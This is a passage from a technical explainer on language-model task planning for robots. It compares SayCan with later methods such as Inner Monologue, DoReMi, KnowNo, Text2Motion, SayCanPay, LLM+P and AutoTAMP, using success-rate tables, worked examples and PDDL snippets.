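To complete nine out of ten eight-skill requests, the robot would need each skill to work 98.7% of the time. Skills that fail once in 20 attempts look good in a demonstration, but if every skill failed that often, about a third of these requests would fail.

The same arithmetic applies to SayCan's scores. Suppose a typical request took four skills. The robot completed 88% of valid plans in the mock kitchen, which implies a success rate of about 97% per skill and 77% over eight skills. In the real kitchen, it completed 74%, which implies about 93% per skill and 55% over eight. Real skills aren't equally reliable, and driving to a known position probably fails less often than picking up a bag of chips.

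Errors compound in the planner as well, since it has to choose correctly at every step and then stop at the right moment. With FLAN, SayCan planned seven of the 15 long-horizon requests correctly, and the robot completed five. Eight of the ten failures came from bad plans, so better low-level control alone would have prevented only two.

### A better language model

Replacing FLAN with PaLM raised planning success in the mock kitchen from 70% to 84%, cutting bad plans by nearly half, and raised execution success from 61% to 74%. The robot completed 87% of valid plans with FLAN and 88% with PaLM, as one would expect if only the planner had changed. This is a good argument for dividing the work, because the robot completed more requests without learning any new motions. Improving the planner alone has a limit, though, since with the same low-level controllers the robot would still have failed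 at about one request in eight even if every plan had been valid.

Model size was only part of the explanation. When the models wrote plans freely, without affordance scores, PaLM planned 38% of requests correctly with 8 billion parameters, 72% with 62 billion and 74% with 540 billion. FLAN planned 43% correctly, although it is more than twice the size of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters added only about two correct plans out of 101, and the smaller of those two models did better on long tasks, with 73% against 60%.

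The examples in the prompt mattered more than that. In the text-only simulator, SayCan got 10% right with no examples, 64% with one, 82% with four, 80% with eight and 88% with 17, so most of the gain came from the first example. Much of the improvement was in learning when to stop. Without any examples, SayCan got 52% right if the test ignored whether the plan ended properly.

PaLM could also plan in other languages. Ahn and colleagues tried three requests, each in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, and 11 of the 12 plans were valid. The invalid plan was for a French request for help with a spilled Coke.

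### Do failures still fall in the same places in 2026?

SayCan's robot had the coordinates of every object from the start, so it was very unlikely to fail at finding an object such as the sponge. Later robots that have to search for objects show how much easier this made its task.

*Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning for General Purpose Service Robots* (Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara, 2026) tested a Toyota robot on household commands from RoboCup@Home, a competition for domestic robots. The language model first sorts a command into one of 28 categories, then writes one function call at a time, such as "Navigation", "DetectObject" or "Grasp". The robot was tested on ten commands in a laboratory copy of the competition's four-room arena. All ten plans were correct, but the robot completed six tasks.

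In one of the four failures, the software that picks out objects in the camera image missed a bottle of green tea under the room's lighting, and the robot never reached the grasping step. In another, the robot had to identify a person by shirt colour and ran out of time after 30 seconds, although the person was in view the whole time. In a third, errors in the robot's estimate of its own position left it standing in the wrong place for the next step. Recognition failures were the most common, and Sim and colleagues observed no manipulation failures.

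That absence is weak evidence. A robot that fumbled one task in four would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten without a fumble, and guiding or following a person doesn't involve grasping. Sim and colleagues say that ten trials are enough to identify which parts fail but too few to give reliable failure rates.

Planning still fails sometimes, despite the score of ten out of ten. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the three models tested, produced a valid sequence 88% of the time on 100 generated commands. Two smaller models that can run on a laptop managed 54% and 33%. All three received the correct category in advance, so these figures exclude sorting mistakes. Earlier plans made from a single long prompt contained errors that SayCan's users would have recognised. One told the robot to hand over a cola before it had left the table to return to the person.

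*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to keep paying attention to the planner. Three robots (a fixed arm, a two-armed mobile robot and a wheeled base), each with its own language model, had to find objects around a room and put them in a basket. The team completed five of eight trials with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and all eight with Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model that the researchers had trained on 30,390 decisions from simulated tasks. An older method for coordinating the robots completed four.

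If the lower-level software was the same throughout, as it seems to have been, the planner caused the difference in results. But eight trials per planner is weak evidence. If the first two planners had been equally good, GPT-4o would still have had all three failures about one time in ten.

Some of the planning errors that Yu and colleagues catalogue are familiar. A drone sent a request to open a refrigerator to an arm bolted to a table, much like suggesting a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. Robots also kept working on jobs they had already finished. A rival system, which used one language model to direct a whole simulated team, still stopped too early. The team had to put a book, a fork and soap in a tray. The model counted a tube of toothpaste as progress, classed the job as more or less complete, and kept the robots waiting while the fork was still missing.

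Yu and colleagues sort the real robots' failures into perception, planning and execution errors, but don't count them. The execution errors are the familiar ones of failed navigation, slipping grasps and inaccurate placement. The perception errors include missed objects, unstable predictions of where to grip, and wrong judgments about whether an action had worked. GPT-4o made these judgments from a camera image after each action, and when it was wrong, the robots planned their next steps from a false account of what had happened. SayCan's robot had no opportunity to make this kind of error.

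## What happens when an action fails or the robot is unsure?

SayCan's prompt records only the chosen skills, so the robot can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high affordance score. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Later systems report results back to the planner, check for problems during the motion, or ask a person for help. Some also have the robot ask for clarification before acting when a request is ambiguous.

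### One dropped can

Suppose someone asks for a Coke. The robot has found the can, and SayCan chooses "pick up the coke can". The gripper closes, the can slips out and lands upright on the counter, and the controller finishes its motion. SayCan adds the step to the prompt and scores the list again, with these illustrative numbers:

| Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
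| Bring it to you | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.768 |
| Put down the coke can | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.040 |
| Pick up the coke can | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The camera does affect the score for picking up the can, which is 0.70 because the can is in view and within reach. But that score estimates only whether a pick would work. The language score covers whether a pick is needed, and it is based on a prompt that already lists the can as picked up. Even if the language model put all of its remaining probability, 0.20, on a second attempt, the product of the two scores would be only 0.14.

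So the robot drives to the person with an empty gripper. Placing always has an affordance score of 1.0, so the robot then makes the motion of putting down a can it doesn't have, and SayCan chooses "done". Someone who read only the list of chosen skills would see no mistake in the plan.

### Writing the result into the prompt

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, closes the loop with text. After each skill, the software adds a short description of what happened to the prompt, and the language model chooses the next step with that description in front of it. With feedback, SayCan's language score p(ℓ | i, ℓ₀, …, ℓₙ₋₁) becomes:

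p(ℓ | i, ℓ₀, f₀, …, ℓₙ₋₁, fₙ₋₁)

Here f₀ is the text returned after the first step, f₁ is the text returned after the second, and so on. The language model needs no retraining, because the feedback is text, which the model already takes as input.

Huang and colleagues used three kinds of feedback. A success detector reports whether the last skill worked. A scene description lists the objects in view or the finished parts of the task. The planner can also ask a question, such as which drink the person would like, and the person's answer goes into the prompt.

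The can is back on the counter, and the prompt now contains "pick up the coke can" followed by a note that it failed. Another attempt is the natural continuation. If the language score for picking up the can rises to 0.75 and the score for driving to the person falls to 0.10, the products are 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and 0.096, so the robot tries to pick up the can again.

Retrying failed skills can greatly improve the chance of finishing a long task. Suppose each skill works 90% of the time, the detector is never wrong, and a failed attempt leaves everything as it was. Allowing one retry per skill raises each skill's success rate to 99%, and the chance of completing eight skills in a row rises from 43% to 92%. Making each skill 99% reliable on the first attempt would take far more work.

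Huang and colleagues first tested this on a simulated table, with random noise added to a learned pick-and-place policy. One task was to put blocks into bowls of the same colour. The policy had not been trained on this task as a whole, and never completed it alone. With a language model as planner and a list of the objects, the robot succeeded 56% of the time. Success reports raised that to 70%, and descriptions of the progress so far raised it to 82%.

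They then ran each task family in SayCan's kitchen both with and without people deliberately interfering to make skills fail.

| Task family | SayCan, undisturbed | With success reports, undisturbed | SayCan, disturbed | With success reports, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Manipulation with driving | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Drawers | 83% | 83% | 0% | 44% |

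Success reports made little difference when nobody interfered. When people did interfere, SayCan almost never finished, while the version with success reports finished a quarter to nearly half of its tasks. That is much better than nothing, but most of the disturbed runs still failed. Across both conditions, SayCan completed 31% of the tasks and the version with success reports completed 49%. Adding object lists brought the total to 60%, although people in the kitchen supplied those lists, so the best figure includes some human eyesight. (A score of 12.5% suggests eight attempts, so single cells of the table don't mean much.)

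### Checking while the robot is still moving

Inner Monologue gets feedback only when a skill ends, so if the robot drops the can two seconds into a thirty-second drive, it finishes the drive before it can respond. *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checks for problems while the skill is running.

In DoReMi, the language model chooses the next skill and then writes the conditions that should hold while the robot carries it out. If the robot has picked up a box and the next skill is "go to the gray table", the condition is that the robot is holding the box. Every 0.2 seconds, a vision-language model checks a camera image to see whether the condition holds, which takes less than 0.1 seconds. If it does not hold, the robot abandons the skill, the software adds the broken condition to the prompt, and the language model plans again from there.

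The controller keeps running at its own rate throughout. The check is much too slow to keep the robot balanced or catch a slipping cup, but it's fast enough to stop the robot from walking across the room without the box it's supposed to carry.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid that walked using a learned policy and handled objects partly through a simplified picking action. They caused failures at random. The results below are for the harshest settings, where the robot had a 4% chance every second of dropping whatever it was carrying. In one column, Inner Monologue receives perfect reports, which no real detector could supply.

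| Task | SayCan | Inner Monologue | Inner Monologue, perfect reports | DoReMi | DoReMi, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Carry a box | 42% | 46% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Collect food | 18% | 21% | 96% | 37% | 91% |

(SayCan here stands for a language-model planner that assumes every step works. Guo and colleagues don't mention affordance scores in their description of it.)

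Guo and colleagues give two reasons for DoReMi's advantage: it reacts sooner, and it gives the vision-language model a narrower question. We can use their table to separate the two. In the obstacle task, only timing matters. Inner Monologue's success rate stays at 40% even with perfect reports, because they arrive at the end of a skill, after the robot has already walked into something.

When the robot carries a box, perfect reports raise Inner Monologue's success rate from 46% to 96%, even though the reports arrive no earlier. The quality of the reports therefore explains nearly all of the difference in success, and reacting sooner mainly saves time. DoReMi with extra training took 37 seconds on average, compared with 61 for Inner Monologue with perfect reports, because DoReMi turned back for the box before finishing the walk.

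An open-ended description from the vision-language model may leave out the one fact the planner needs. For example, "A robot stands in a living room" is true whether or not the box is on the floor. Asking a yes-or-no question about the box makes that omission less likely.

Collecting food was harder because the scene contained more than 20 objects, and the untrained checker often got the answer wrong. The team gave it extra training on 128 pairs of images and text from only five demonstrations, and success rose from 37% to 91%. The same training cut the average time to notice a dropped box from 2.5 seconds to 0.6, even though the box wasn't in those demonstrations. The untrained checker ran five times a second, so it typically missed a dropped box about a dozen times before noticing.

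Similar tests with a simulated arm gave smaller gains. When the arm misplaced blocks by up to 3 centimetres and sometimes dropped them, DoReMi succeeded in stacking them 55% of the time, Inner Monologue 34% and SayCan 21%. Even with perfect reports, Inner Monologue reached only 64%, because each run had to finish within 20 seconds and the placements kept missing.

### When the report is wrong

If a success detector wrongly reports that a grasp succeeded, the robot goes on with an empty gripper, just as SayCan's robot did. If it wrongly reports a failure, the robot may reach for a sponge it is already holding.

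Suppose a skill works 90 times out of 100, and a detector judges both successes and failures correctly 90% of the time. It will report nine of the ten failures, but also report failure after nine of the 90 successes, so half of its failure reports will be false. If the skill worked 99 times out of 100, the same detector would report about 11 failures in every 100 attempts, and only about one would be real. Detectors therefore need to improve as skills do, or most of the robot's corrections will be for failures that didn't happen.

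Frequent checks give more chances for a false alarm. At five checks a second, a 30-second skill gets 150 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 78% of such skills would stop for no reason. The true figure would be lower, because consecutive camera images look alike and so the checks aren't independent. False alarms did little harm in DoReMi's box task. In runs without any drops, the robot succeeded 97% of the time with DoReMi and 98% with SayCan.

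Guo and colleagues point out that a checker based only on vision can miss things that are hidden or at an awkward angle. For example, a gripper may cover the can it is supposed to be holding. A force sensor in the fingers would help, and DoReMi could use one, but someone has to install it and convert its readings into an answer the planner can use.

### Retries that cannot succeed

If an attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.7, three attempts give a 97% chance of success. Retrying doesn't help when p = 0, as when a can has rolled under a cabinet, but the prompt contains the same text, "the pick failed", in both cases.

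A failure report is more useful when it includes the cause. If the report is "I am not near the door", the planner can have the robot walk there first, and if it is "I am already holding something", the planner can have the robot put the object down. But the software can only report causes it was built to detect. If the lighting hides a can from the camera, the software may report that there is no can. The planner may then send the robot to another room, which would be sensible if the report were true.

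A retry limit would at least end the loop, and the planner could then try another object or give up. If the robot can't pick up an object at all, somebody else has to do the job.

### Calling a person

*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) adds "help" to the robot's list of skills. The planner, OpenAI's o3, chooses one action at a time and receives a success or failure signal after each. When an action fails, the planner can retry it, try something else or ask for help. To ask for help, it writes a request that describes the problem, and planning pauses.

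A remote operator then does the job by controlling the robot through a headset. The operator reports the result in ordinary words, for example that the towel is now on top of the other robot. That report goes into the prompt, and the planner continues from the new situation. Without it, the planner might send the robot to look for a towel that the operator has already moved.

The test was to collect six pieces of trash in a mock home within 25 minutes. A wheeled robot with an arm picked things up, and a small second robot carried them to the trash area in a box. Twelve people each took part under three conditions:

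| Condition | Average pieces collected | Easy pieces | Hard pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person controls both robots throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Robot asks for help when needed | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Robots work alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The robots working alone received success signals and could replan, but they delivered no pieces in any of the 12 runs. They typically kept looking for an object they couldn't detect, or dropped one without noticing and went on searching for it. These runs show that retrying achieves little when a robot keeps repeating something that doesn't work. Some grasps may have succeeded, since a piece counted only when it reached the trash area.

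The assisted robots did clearly better than the robots alone. The difference between assistance and full human control wasn't statistically significant, but with 12 people and averages of 1.6 and 2.7, that is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Hard pieces account for most of the gap. Some participants answered the robot's request with written instructions instead of taking the controls, and the instructions didn't convey enough. Others bumped the robots into each other while placing things in the box.

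Everyone also went through the conditions in the same order, starting with full control, so practice may have affected the results. More importantly, no condition had human help without the written report, so the experiment shows that a person's help gets the job moving again, but not how much updating the plan adds.

A help skill also doesn't solve the problem of detecting failures. If the robot drops a bottle and doesn't detect it, nothing triggers a call for help. Some of the success signals were also quite weak. Driving counted as successful if the software could find a path, but finding a path doesn't guarantee that the robot arrives.

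### Asking before acting

All of these methods start after something has gone wrong, but sometimes it is better to involve a person earlier. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A success detector would report success with either, since the robot would have put a bowl in the microwave.

A prompt can instruct a language model to ask for help when it is uncertain, but the model may be confident and wrong, or it may ask about everything, and the user can't choose how often it errs. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule called KnowNo, which lets the user set a target, such as the right action in at least 85% of situations, and has the robot ask for help as often as that target requires.

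KnowNo first turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model receives the request and a text description of the objects present, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The language model then answers with one letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score.

SayCan tends to score long descriptions lower than short ones, whatever their merits. The letters solve this problem because each is a single token, so "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" no longer loses points for its length.

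These scores are not yet reliable probabilities, since an answer scored 0.70 might be right 90% or 40% of the time. KnowNo handles this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

### How KnowNo sets the cut-off

The method needs a calibration set, a collection of example situations in which people have marked the correct option. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. For each example, the software looks up the score f that the language model gave to the correct option and calculates:

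κ = 1 − f

A large κ means that the model gave the right answer a low score. The software sorts the 400 values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, which is called q̂. Here N is 400, ε is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 85%, ε is 0.15 and the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose score is at least 1 − q̂.

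Suppose q̂ comes out at 0.80, so the cut-off is 0.20. Someone asks for the bowl to go in the microwave, and the options score as follows (option E is close to zero here):

| Option | Score | At least 0.20? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.07 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.03 | No |

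The robot asks for help if more than one option remains. Here two remain, so it asks which bowl the person means. Had the scores been 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, only the plastic bowl would have remained, and the robot would have gone ahead. SayCan would have chosen the highest-scoring option in both cases, regardless of how close the scores were.

The 85% follows from an argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its κ is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions when we sort all the values together. The chance that it falls in one of the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. In those cases κ is no larger than q̂, so the correct option scored at least 1 − q̂ and is in the set. This holds even if the language model's scores are bad, but bad scores produce a lower cut-off, larger sets and more questions.

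That 85% is an average over all possible calibration sets. An unlucky set of 400 could give a cut-off that is too high, and with about one set in a hundred, coverage would be 81% of new situations or less. Ren and colleagues therefore use a somewhat stricter error rate in the calculation, so that 85% coverage holds for 99 out of 100 calibration sets.

A task with several steps needs another adjustment because errors compound. What the robot encounters at each step also depends on what it did earlier, so the steps aren't independent samples from the same distribution. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as a single example and give it the lowest score that any correct step received. If that score is above the cut-off, the scores of the other correct steps are too. The same cut-off then works at every step, and the target applies to the whole task.

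### How often the robot had to ask

In one experiment, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes. The prompt revealed only some of those tastes, but the robot could ask for help. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 runs, the robot planned correctly in 76% and completed the task in 74%. Without help, it planned correctly in only 41%. But when help was available, it asked at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of runs.

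That is a lot of questions, but the tasks were designed to be ambiguous, and a robot without the missing information can do little except ask. KnowNo needed fewer questions than a simpler method, which adds up the scores of the options, highest first, until the total passes a chosen threshold. When that threshold was set to give the same planning success as KnowNo, the simpler method asked at 72% of the steps and in every run.

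The other main test used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with requests like the one about the bowl. Here the target was 85%:

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simpler set of options | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

A separate test without the physical robot used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but it had to ask for help 86% of the time.

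### What the guarantee leaves out

In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly 87% of the time, above the target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of action, and Ren and colleagues say it assumes the robot can carry out whatever the planner chooses. If the gripper drops the plastic bowl on the way to the microwave, the task fails even though the plan was correct.

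The guarantee also depends on new situations resembling the calibration set. If somebody calibrates the robot in an office kitchen and moves it to a family home, the argument about ranks no longer applies, and the robot has no built-in way to detect this. The list of objects must be correct too. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the language model is left with only one plausible option and the robot doesn't ask for help. When the robot does ask, the person who answers must choose correctly.

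Even when all of this holds, 85% is an average, so the errors could all fall on one kind of request. A robot that handled every request about drinks correctly and every request about microwaves incorrectly might still meet the target if microwave requests were rare enough. An owner who cares mostly about preventing fires would need a separate calibration for microwave requests, or a limit that doesn't depend on the planner.

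*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of later work, presents KnowNo as a statistical rule for seeking help, instead of an uncalibrated confidence threshold. That seems fair. KnowNo's set of candidate actions indicates whether the planner has settled on what to do, but not whether the skill will work, so a robot would ideally have an affordance score as well.

### Fewer questions, and options closer to the motion

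*CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce the number of questions the robot asks by training the language model with the later conformal step in mind, so that fewer wrong options pass the cut-off. In its experiments, this consistently gave smaller sets of options and fewer requests for help than the other methods tested. Asking less often is probably the most practical improvement for people who live with the robot, because they may stop reading its questions if every job begins with one.

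*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) does more than KnowNo to address the gap between choosing an action and carrying it out. It starts with possible motions from the robot's own learned policy, whereas KnowNo starts with sentences from a language model. The software predicts the result of each motion and describes it in words. A vision-language model then judges which descriptions fit the request, and conformal prediction uses its scores to produce a set of options. The calibration scoring is deliberately cautious and penalizes leaving out any suitable option.

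For the bowl in the microwave, the planner would therefore compare actions the arm might actually take next, including a grasp that would tip the bowl over. This makes the low-level controller's behavior part of the decision, which KnowNo did not do. The method still relies on predictions, so if the software predicts a firm grip and the bowl slips, the robot needs something like DoReMi's checks to notice.

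## How can a robot check a whole plan and not only the next action?

A grasp can succeed and still ruin the plan. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a can on a low shelf. The robot can grip the can from above or from the side. Gripping from above works slightly more often, but there is no room under the next shelf for a hand on top of the can. With illustrative numbers:

| Grip | Chance that the pick works | Chance that the placement then works | Chance of both |
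|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| From the side | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

SayCan's affordance score covers only the next skill, so "pick up the can" would rightly get a high score. The picking controller then chooses a grip without any information about the shelf. If that grip doesn't work at the shelf, the robot can only put the can down somewhere and start again, probably with the same grip.

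### Multiplying along the sequence

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) predicts how a whole sequence of actions will go before the robot moves. In the paper's main example, a blue box is out of the arm's reach. The robot has to pick up a hook, pull the box closer, pick up the box and place it on a rack. Where the robot grips the hook determines whether it can pull the box close enough.

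Each skill in Text2Motion has adjustable parameters, such as the position of a grasp or the length of a pull. It also has a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the chance that the skill works in state s with parameters a, and a learned model that predicts the state afterwards. The software can therefore work through a sequence of H skills on paper, using each predicted state as the start of the next skill. It looks for the parameters a₁ to a_H that maximise the expected value of this product:

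Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)

Because the software adjusts all the parameters together, it can choose a slightly worse grip on the hook if that makes the pull much more likely to work. In the can example, the robot would grip from the side.

The language model first turns the request into conditions that software can check, such as the red box and the blue box both being on the rack. It then proposes several complete sequences. The software optimises each one, discards those predicted to miss the goal, and picks the one with the highest product. If none is left, the software adds a single skill to the plan. It chooses that skill as SayCan does, by multiplying a language score by a value, but it uses the value for the predicted state. It then asks the language model for complete sequences that continue from that skill.

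The goal check also replaces SayCan's "done" option. Lin and colleagues compared the two in a simpler version of their planner, changing nothing else, and success was 10% higher with the goal check.

A value function can give a high score to a skill in a situation unlike anything in its training, such as placing a dish that isn't in the gripper. SayCan has the same problem because it gives placing a fixed score of 1.0. Text2Motion uses several copies of each value function and rejects a skill when their estimates differ by more than a set amount.

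The test had six tabletop tasks with ten random arrangements each. Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of runs, and the comparison planners, modelled on the earlier methods SayCan and Inner Monologue, succeeded in 13%. These planners used the same skills but considered only the next one. Their success rate never passed 20% on these tasks, although they completed between 50% and 80% of the subgoals. The robot could get most of the way through a task and then be unable to do the remaining step.

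The Inner Monologue version received a description of the scene after every skill and did about as well as the SayCan version, which received none. Both could also retry a failed skill, while Text2Motion could only recalculate the parameters of the remaining skills. Feedback helps when a can slips, but here the robot needed to grip the hook differently several steps earlier.

Lin and colleagues chose tasks in which early steps constrain later ones, so the 13% can't be used to estimate how well SayCan would fetch a soda. Their robot also had the positions of all relevant objects from the start.

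In three of the tasks, neither the request nor the scene description indicated whether a box was within reach. A version that asked the language model only for complete sequences failed to find a plan in 80% of these runs, while a version that built the plan one skill at a time, checking each against the value functions, found one in over 90%. The value functions accounted for how far the arm could reach, which the language model could not determine from its input.

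### Adding a score for progress

A plan can be feasible and still waste time. Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, add a third score for how much an action helps to finish the task:

score = p(say) × p(can) × p(pay)

"Say" is the language model's probability, "can" is a feasibility score, and "pay" comes from a small network trained on expert plans. The last action of a plan counts as 1, the one before it as δ, the one before that as δ², and so on, with δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.6, an action three steps before the last counts as 0.6³, or about 0.22. Actions taken from unrelated plans count as 0.

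SayCanPay also uses beam search, which develops several plans at once. It usually holds three partial plans, and the language model suggests six next actions for each. The software scores all 18 extended plans and keeps the best three. A plan that starts with a less obvious step can therefore be kept if its later steps score well.

The table gives the number of successful plans out of 100 in simulated tasks, with Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters:

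| Task | One plan, say × can | One plan, all three scores | Three plans, say × can | Three plans, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 48 | 50 | 68 | 70 |
| Blocks into bowls | 52 | 54 | 52 | 56 |
| Fetching objects through locked doors | 81 | 88 | 94 | 94 |
| Household activities | 49 | 52 | 52 | 53 |

Keeping three plans helped a lot in two of the tasks. The payoff score added little to success but did more for efficiency. When three plans were kept in the blocks and bowls task, adding the score raised the number of plans as short as the expert's from 42 to 56.

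The feasibility and payoff networks need 400 to 800 expert plans for each kind of task, and they can make planning worse on other kinds. Hazra and colleagues tested the block task with changes such as unfamiliar colours and longer sequences. With Flan-T5, another language model, 96 of 100 plans succeeded when the software used only the model's scores, but 24 did when it added the feasibility and payoff scores, so a bad feasibility score can evidently be worse than none.

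Scoring also can't select an action that the language model never suggests. With one plan and all three scores, success on the Tower of Hanoi rose from 50 to 92 when the researchers made sure the right action was always among the candidates. SayCanPay plans only in words, so it would have missed the problem with the can and the shelf.

### Giving the search to a classical planner

Another approach uses the language model as a translator and leaves the search to a classical planner, a descendant of Shakey's STRIPS. Most such planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. The domain file contains the rules of the world, including every action. A simple action for picking things up could look like this:

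```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?thing ?place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?place)
                     (thing-at ?thing ?place)
                     (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?thing)
               (not (thing-at ?thing ?place))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks that the planner fills in. The robot may pick up a thing only if they are in the same place and the robot's hand is empty. Afterwards the robot is holding the thing, and the two facts marked "not" are no longer true, as with the "delete" list in STRIPS.

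The problem file describes one particular job. For a sponge on the counter and a spill on the table, it could contain:

```
(:init (robot-at table) (thing-at sponge counter) (hand-empty))
(:goal (thing-at sponge table))
```

With similar actions for moving and putting down, the planner would find a four-step plan: go to the counter, pick up the sponge, go to the table, and put down the sponge.

In the method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, an expert writes the domain file once, and a language model writes the problem file for each request, guided by one worked example. A planner called Fast Downward then searches for a plan. The researchers tested GPT-4 with and without the planner on seven kinds of problem, with 20 of each:

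| Problem | GPT-4 alone, correct plan | With planner, correct plan | With planner, shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% | 10% |

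Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the problem file. For the floor tiles, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the planner could not move the robots. Without the worked example, the method solved none of the problems.

Liu and colleagues also had a one-handed home robot put away a mustard bottle and throw out a soup can. In the plan GPT-4 wrote alone, the robot took the bottle to the pantry and then went back for the can, at a travel cost of 31. In the planner's version, the robot carried the bottle as far as the can, put it down to throw out the can, and then picked it up again, at a travel cost of 22. A method that scores one step at a time is unlikely to choose putting down an object the robot is supposed to deliver.

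### Deadlines and locked doors

The basic form of PDDL describes which facts hold before and after an action, but not how long anything takes. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *AutoTAMP*, translate requests into signal temporal logic, which can express deadlines. For example, "reach the kitchen within 30 seconds and stay out of the bathroom" becomes:

F[0,30] enter(kitchen) ∧ G[0,30] not_enter(bathroom)

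F means "at some time in this interval", G means "throughout this interval" and ∧ means "and". A formal planner then uses a map of the rooms and the robot's top speed to work out the order of the rooms and a timed route together.

Two checks look for mistakes in the translation. A simple program finds errors in the formula's grammar and returns them to the language model. Once the planner has a route, the language model compares the predicted sequence of rooms with the original request and rewrites the formula if they disagree. The results with GPT-4 on simulated floor plans were:

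| Task | SayCan | GPT-4 plans, with feasibility feedback | AutoTAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit rooms, no firm deadline | 90% | 92% | 82.5% |
| Visit rooms, firm deadline | 47.5% | 49% | 82% |
| Collect keys to open doors | 0% | 0% | 87.7% |

On the easiest task the translation did more harm than good, because any order of rooms led to a possible route and a mistranslated formula could still spoil the result. The other planners did far worse than AutoTAMP when the task had a deadline or doors that needed the right key. The checks also raised AutoTAMP's success on the task with keys, from 42.7% without either check to 70% with the grammar check and 87.7% with both. The second check still relies on a language model to find errors in its own translation, so it can't prove that the translation is correct.

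### What the planner guarantees

A classical planner returns only plans that, according to its input files, meet each action's preconditions before that action starts and achieve the goal by the end. Many of these planners will also find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time. Using a classical planner restores the guarantee that robots lost when language models replaced STRIPS.

But the files may not match the request or the room. If the language model writes "side table" where the person meant the kitchen table, the planner produces a valid plan for the wrong table. If somebody has moved the sponge since the robot last looked, the plan is still valid for the problem file, but the robot drives to an empty counter. The robot still needs the kind of feedback that Inner Monologue and DoReMi provide.

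A planner can fail just because the goal and the actions are described in different words. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) tested the planner Fast Downward on simulated household tasks and block stacking. It solved every household task when the goal used the same terms as the actions. When the terms differed, as with a goal of "heated" and an action called "toast", it solved 44% of the household tasks and none of the block tasks. EvoPlan solved 98% to 100% of these tasks. It has a language model match the two vocabularies, then propose plans and repair them until a checking program accepts one. The matching would presumably have helped Fast Downward about as much, since it performed well when the terms agreed.

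### Hybrids in 2026

In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, Kawabe and Takano (2026) use layers of language models to direct a team of two to four simulated robots. The top layer splits up the request, the next assigns parts to types of robot, and the lowest writes a planning problem in PDDL for each robot. The planner Fast Downward then solves these problems. If it fails, the language models edit their own prompts and try again, up to five times.

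One request was to put a tomato in the fridge and turn off the light. The first plan failed because the fridge was still closed. The system added a reminder to its prompt, and in the second plan another robot opened the door but then stood in the way. The system added a reminder to move aside, and the third plan worked.

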